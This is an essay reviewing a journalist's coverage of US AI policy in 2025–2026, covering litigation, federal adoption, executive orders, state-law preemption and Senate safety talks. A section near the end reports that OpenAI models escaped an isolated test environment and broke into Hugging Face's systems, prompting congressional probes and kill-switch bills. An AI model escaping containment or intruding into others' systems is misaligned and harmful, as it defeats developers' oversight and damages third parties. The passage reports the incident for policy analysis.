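Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. Kelley (2026) covered it the next morning in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The summary leads with national security, reporting that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat. Washington Technology, whose readers are contractors, also ran the story, which notes that the designation had made it harder for Anthropic to work with government clients. Huamani, writing for the Associated Press,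 gave more weight to free speech. Lin wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing the government. Both accounts are fair, since Lin found the punishment retaliatory partly because she saw no real evidence of a threat.

The ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, because Lin accepted that it may choose its own suppliers. She objected to the wider penalties and to the government imposing them without a fair process. The order on "woke" AI is gentler, since a vendor that breaks its rules gets a chance to fix the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal. Anthropic also had a narrower case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, so the decision in Kelley's headline did not end the dispute.

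### Pilots, staff and missing records

Even an agency with an approved vendor may struggle to use AI widely. The Google Public Sector report that Kelley covered lists security fears and workforce shortages among the main obstacles. GovExec's summary omits the number of people or agencies the company consulted and the exact share of projects that were still pilots, so anyone citing the findings would need to check the report for those figures.

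Several of Kelley's other stories make the claim about staff plausible. House Democrats questioned the White House's technology lead about how staff turnover would affect the AI Action Plan, and several feared that the 2026 budget request wouldn't fund the plan. Kelley and Natalie Alms reported that a Trump budget proposal paired deep cuts at many civilian agencies with a promise to maintain investment in emerging technologies. During a government shutdown, Kelley reported that agencies could still get discounted software through OneGov, a government-wide purchasing program, but might lack the money or people to use it. Some of the offers were about to expire.

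According to Kelley's Nextgov/FCW archive, the director of the National Science Foundation resigned soon after the firings of 2025, but in 2026 the foundation launched a center to help turn the National AI Research Resource from a pilot into a permanent program. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data. The launch shows that the foundation kept its AI plans despite the cuts, but it doesn't show whether the foundation had enough staff to carry them out.

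In August 2025 Nextgov/FCW ran a story headlined "Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says". That hope and the Democrats' worry could both be justified. AI may save time on routine work, but agencies still need specialists to buy it, test it and notice its mistakes. If those specialists leave first, the savings may take longer.

Adoption has gone further at the Pentagon. Kelley reported in Defense One that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had approval for work at every level of classification, which removes one of the security barriers that hold back pilots. Emil Michael's goal of AI on every desktop also now looks more plausible. Nextgov/FCW reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users, though that figure doesn't show how often they use it or whether it improves their work.

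Outsiders have trouble learning what agencies do with AI. Kelley reported for GovExec that the nonprofit Democracy Forward sued four agencies for records of whether and how they had used AI to carry out Trump's policies. The 2024 edition of the public inventories listed more than two thousand uses of AI, but an entry may describe a tool without showing which decisions it influenced. In 2025, Friedler and Selbst were unsure whether future inventories would still include the information about risks that Biden's administration had added.

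### The orders of 2026

Trump's 2026 policies toward AI companies have been less uniform than his speeches. On June 2 he signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and a national security memorandum followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw in them a "more cautious, custodial stance" after companies had operated with relatively few restrictions. Both documents are also meant to speed up the adoption of advanced AI.

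National security uses of AI have long had their own rules. Before Biden signed his memorandum on the subject, Kelley reported for Defense One that the classified document would probably propose banning AI from certain tasks. Outsiders can't easily check how agencies carry out classified instructions, so coverage of them depends more than usual on what officials choose to disclose.

In September some AI industry leaders publicly called for restraint, asking to "pace the frontier". Kelley covered Trump's response in "Trump redoubles pro-AI stance amid calls to slow development". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, named the leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen,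 according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted his alternative to new guardrails, a "SMART PRESIDENT".

"Redoubles" is a fair word for these remarks, but remarks to reporters don't amend an executive order, so the June directives are better evidence of what agencies had to do. Not everyone in the industry wanted to slow down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger.

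On September 29, Trump hosted both camps at the White House. He signed the "super intelligence" order, and he and the executives signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the companies' technology. Trump praised their "self-policing", and Robles reported that Vice President JD Vance would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

That day Trump also unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people navigate government services. If an agency bought the language model behind it, the contract should include OMB's terms on truth-seeking and neutrality.

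## Congress and the dispute over state AI laws

A president can tell federal agencies how to use AI, but he generally needs Congress to override, or preempt, state law. Republicans have been trying to preempt state AI laws since May 2025, and Kelley has followed this effort in a series of stories that Route Fifty ran. In 2026 she has also covered a newer debate in Congress over what the makers of the most advanced AI should have to do to prevent disasters.

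### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws in H.R. 1, Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It exempted laws that help AI spread and laws that aren't specifically about AI. A state could still have used its ordinary discrimination law against an employer whose hiring software unfairly rejected women, but it probably could not have enforced a rule requiring employers to test such software before using it.

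Rep. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, defended the moratorium at a GovExec event on May 21, 2025, hours before the House passed the bill. Kelley covered his remarks in Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025). McCormick warned that a company with a good product in one state would meet different rules in the next and end up in "regulatory purgatory". He worried most about small firms. Legal work is largely a fixed cost, so studying 50 sets of rules takes a much bigger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. He expected Congress to write national guardrails later.

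Kelley also quoted a letter in which more than 140 consumer protection groups asked House leaders to reject the moratorium. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) thought the moratorium would block Colorado's law on high-risk AI, but was less sure about laws on states' own use of AI. That uncertainty mattered to Route Fifty's readers, some of whom write or follow such laws. The story calls the bill a "Draft Budget Resolution", but a budget resolution would not have had the force of law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) correctly placed the moratorium in H.R. 1.

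H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must stick to budget matters. This helps explain why Senate Republicans turned the moratorium on state AI laws into a condition on federal money. Under their version, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during a marathon voting session, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Blackburn and three other senators offered an amendment to remove the moratorium.

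The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Kelley's report for Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), first describes a ban on enforcing state rules, which fits the House version better than the Senate's, and later explains that states risked losing federal funds. She quotes a defense of the moratorium that Cruz sent before the vote but doesn't say how he voted. Insurance Journal identified Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who wanted to keep the provision, so Cruz must have voted to remove it.

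The tally therefore exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Some of the 99 objected to this version, and others presumably voted against it because they saw that it had lost. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the amendment, hoped the vote would clear the way for a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

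McCormick promised to keep pushing for the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025). By February 2026, one of its supporters, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs a House science subcommittee, was playing it down. He said it had begun as a "messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee. He told Kelley it "was never intended to be a long-term solution" in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He now wanted Congress to pass federal rules and preemption in the same bill.

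McCormick's remarks in May 2025 partly support Obernolte's account, because McCormick also expected federal rules to follow. But Congress could have let the ten-year pause expire without writing any, and Cruz negotiated over its length as though he meant it to become law. Obernolte also spoke after a heavy defeat, which gave him good reason to make the moratorium sound modest.

### Trump's order and the White House's recommendations

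Trump had meanwhile begun to pressure the states himself. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order that Kelley covered in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state laws that interfered with national AI policy. A new task force under the attorney general would challenge such laws in court, and Commerce would withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. White House officials would also draft recommendations for Congress.

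In her opening sentence, Kelley writes that Trump signed an order "to federally preempt" state rules. That was the aim, but the order itself did not overturn any state law, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Limit State AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Taft. A company covered by a state's AI law still had to obey it unless a court blocked it or Congress overrode it.

The order also listed subjects that the recommendations to Congress should leave to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. In her December story, Kelley correctly describes these as exemptions from the recommendations. In her February story on Obernolte, she describes them more loosely as exceptions to the order, which could lead a state official to think that a child safety law was protected from any federal challenge.

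KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that the White House sent the state a memo opposing a child safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and calling it "unfixable". On February 19, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told a conference in Washington that he supported Trump's ambitions for American AI but wanted states to keep authority over safety. He said he would not interfere with a company developing a model to compete with China, but would if it sold sexualized chatbots to children in Utah. He expected the Supreme Court to side with him.

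Kelley covered the speech in Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026). She connected it to the Republican split over the moratorium but did not mention the memo, so Cox's objection reads as a general principle, although he was also in a dispute with the White House at the time. He had already taken this position as one of the 17 Republican governors who signed the letter against the moratorium by Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues (2025).

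The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Kelley's Nextgov/FCW's *White House releases regulatory vision for AI* (2026) lists all seven. The White House wanted Congress to:

- protect children and give parents more control
- safeguard communities, for example from higher electricity bills caused by data centers
- respect creators' rights, while leaving courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use
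- prevent censorship
- encourage innovation, including through "sandboxes" where companies can experiment
- train workers to use AI
- override state laws that impose "undue burdens"

The framework also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies rather than create a new AI regulator. House Republican leaders promised to follow the framework, and two industry groups welcomed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, objected that it would remove state protections while shielding companies from some lawsuits over harm to children. Of the six main stories in this series, this one and the December story give the fullest range of reactions. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the framework's preemption plan.

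### One national rule or fifty state rules

Supporters of a national rule point out that AI products cross state lines. A model trained in California serves users everywhere, so one state's limits on how developers build models can affect people in other states who had no say in them. State rules may also conflict. If one state required equal error rates across groups and another required equal approval rates, a company might be unable to satisfy both with one screening tool. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, whom Kelley quoted in December, argued that splitting core technical rules among 50 states would slow the spread of AI and help foreign competitors. He still wanted states to keep their traditional powers over fraud, privacy, consumer protection and crime.

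Defenders of state authority point first to Congress's record. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated August 3, listed only one enacted federal AI measure, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. If Congress blocks state laws before it agrees on its own, people may have no specific protection in the meantime. States of both parties have been writing laws against a range of consumer harms, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). States also have attorneys general to enforce these laws. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that he had found the idea of locking states out for ten years "really, genuinely scary", though he thought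 the March framework was a step in the right direction.

Each side's case is stronger for some laws than for others. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, which favors national rules on development. But banks, insurers and employers already deal with different state laws, and a state can regulate how a local employer uses hiring software without affecting the model's users elsewhere. The two sides might therefore agree to federal rules on development and state rules on use, provided the federal rules came at the same time as the preemption.

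Obernolte tried roughly this compromise with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a draft for comment on June 4, 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have stopped states from requiring tests before a company releases a model, but not from regulating how people use AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). In return, developers would have faced federal standards on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, which state attorneys general could have enforced. The preemption would have lasted three years.

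Even this version met resistance. Carson told Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had worked with Obernolte on AI, complained that the draft ignored concerns from civil rights and labor groups, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided between compromise and sweeping regulation.

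| Proposal | Effect on states | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI-specific laws for ten years | The Senate rewrote it |
| Senate version, June 2025 | No access to a $500 million fund for states that regulated AI | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | It overturned no state law by itself |
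| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress would override "undue burdens" | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws targeting model development for three years | Congress has not enacted it |

### The Senate split over "catastrophic risk"

By September 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee had become the most likely place for a deal. Cruz was working with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats. Kelley then reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that senior committee members disagreed over how the bill should address safety testing. Her archive lists the story between others about events on September 9 and in mid-September.

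The senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, attributed this to a Senate aide and a lobbyist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also have blocked unsafe models and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. Stan's article draws on Reuters, so it does not independently confirm the details.

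At a hearing, Cantwell argued that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, must lead the testing of the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Suppose a company suspects that its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under a duty of care alone, the company might run its own tests and show the results to the commerce secretary on request, whereas under Cantwell's approach government biologists would lead the testing. This would give the public an independent check, but the government would need enough specialists to keep up with the companies, and NIST's testing center is small.

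The central claim in Kelley's story held up well. Cantwell had already raised her concerns publicly on X on September 9 (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed on the record that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell published her own principles on October 7, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Readers can cite these statements as evidence of the split, but they still need Kelley's sources for anything about the wording under negotiation, which the senators had not made public.

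Unnamed sources were less accurate about the schedule. Before Congress returned from its summer break, some told Semafor that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on September 14 that the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI was the most supportive company. Two weeks later, Cruz said that the committee could not amend and vote on a bill until after the November election. People in a negotiation know what is in dispute, but they may be too hopeful about when it will end. The bill had not become law by early December.

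### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published a bipartisan request for a briefing, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its logs. OpenAI's August 31 reply did not include the logs, and Casar's office released a second letter calling the response insufficient.

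Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has more leverage because he chairs a subcommittee. His letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is dated September 9. He accused the company of redacting important details and called its decision to continue testing "reckless", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He asked 16 questions and set an October 1 deadline, IAPP reported.

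Kelley's headline calls this a "committee investigation", but a subcommittee that oversees disaster management is running it. Axios had obtained the letter and reported the investigation before she did, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley was also pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill he had written with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. That bill had not become law by early December either.

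Other members wanted to change the law in response to the breach. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that House members of both parties proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down advanced systems quickly. Kelley reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, hoped to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, which Nextgov/FCW called "landmark" AI legislation.

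Containment means keeping a model inside its developers' test environment, so it applies earlier than a shutdown switch. A switch helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and the members who asked for the House briefing wanted to know why OpenAI hadn't noticed sooner. Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. Neither the act nor the shutdown bill had become law by early December.

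Two of Kelley's other stories are about how Congress organizes its work. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI if their party won the House. The committee would deal only with AI, whereas AI bills currently go to several committees with many other responsibilities. It might not speed up legislation, because the existing committees would probably resist giving up their power to approve bills. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes the proposal more likely to succeed, but the new House can't create the committee until it meets in January 2027.

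In the second half of September, four House Democrats called for canceling an upcoming recess so that Congress could work on AI, but their party was in the minority and did not control the calendar. Extra days might not have helped, because Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on what their bill should contain. Congress passed no AI safety law before the election.

### One week of technology bills

Kelley's weekly digest covers many proposals that get far less attention than these. According to Nextgov/FCW's summary of one installment, from around the end of August 2026, members of Congress had proposed to label sponsored content on AI platforms, strengthen supply chains for emerging technology and encourage the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The installment's headline also mentions the return of biotech manufacturing to the United States.

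This is useful as an early warning. A company that plans to sell advertising in its chatbot would learn that it might have to label paid recommendations, and it could look up the bill and contact the sponsor. But the headline and summary don't show whether any of these bills could pass. To judge that, the company would need to know whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party, whether the other party has any cosponsors, and above all whether the committee's chair wants to hold a vote. A digest that covers bills as members introduce them also can't report what happens to them later, so the company would need to follow the bill in a tracker like Steptoe's or on Congress's website.

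Some bills appear more than once in Kelley's reporting. "Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill", which GovExec ran in late 2025, covers the reintroduction of a bill against discrimination by algorithms. At the time, other members were again promoting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so Democrats could also offer the bill as an example of the federal protections they wanted before Congress overrode any state's. It had not become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.
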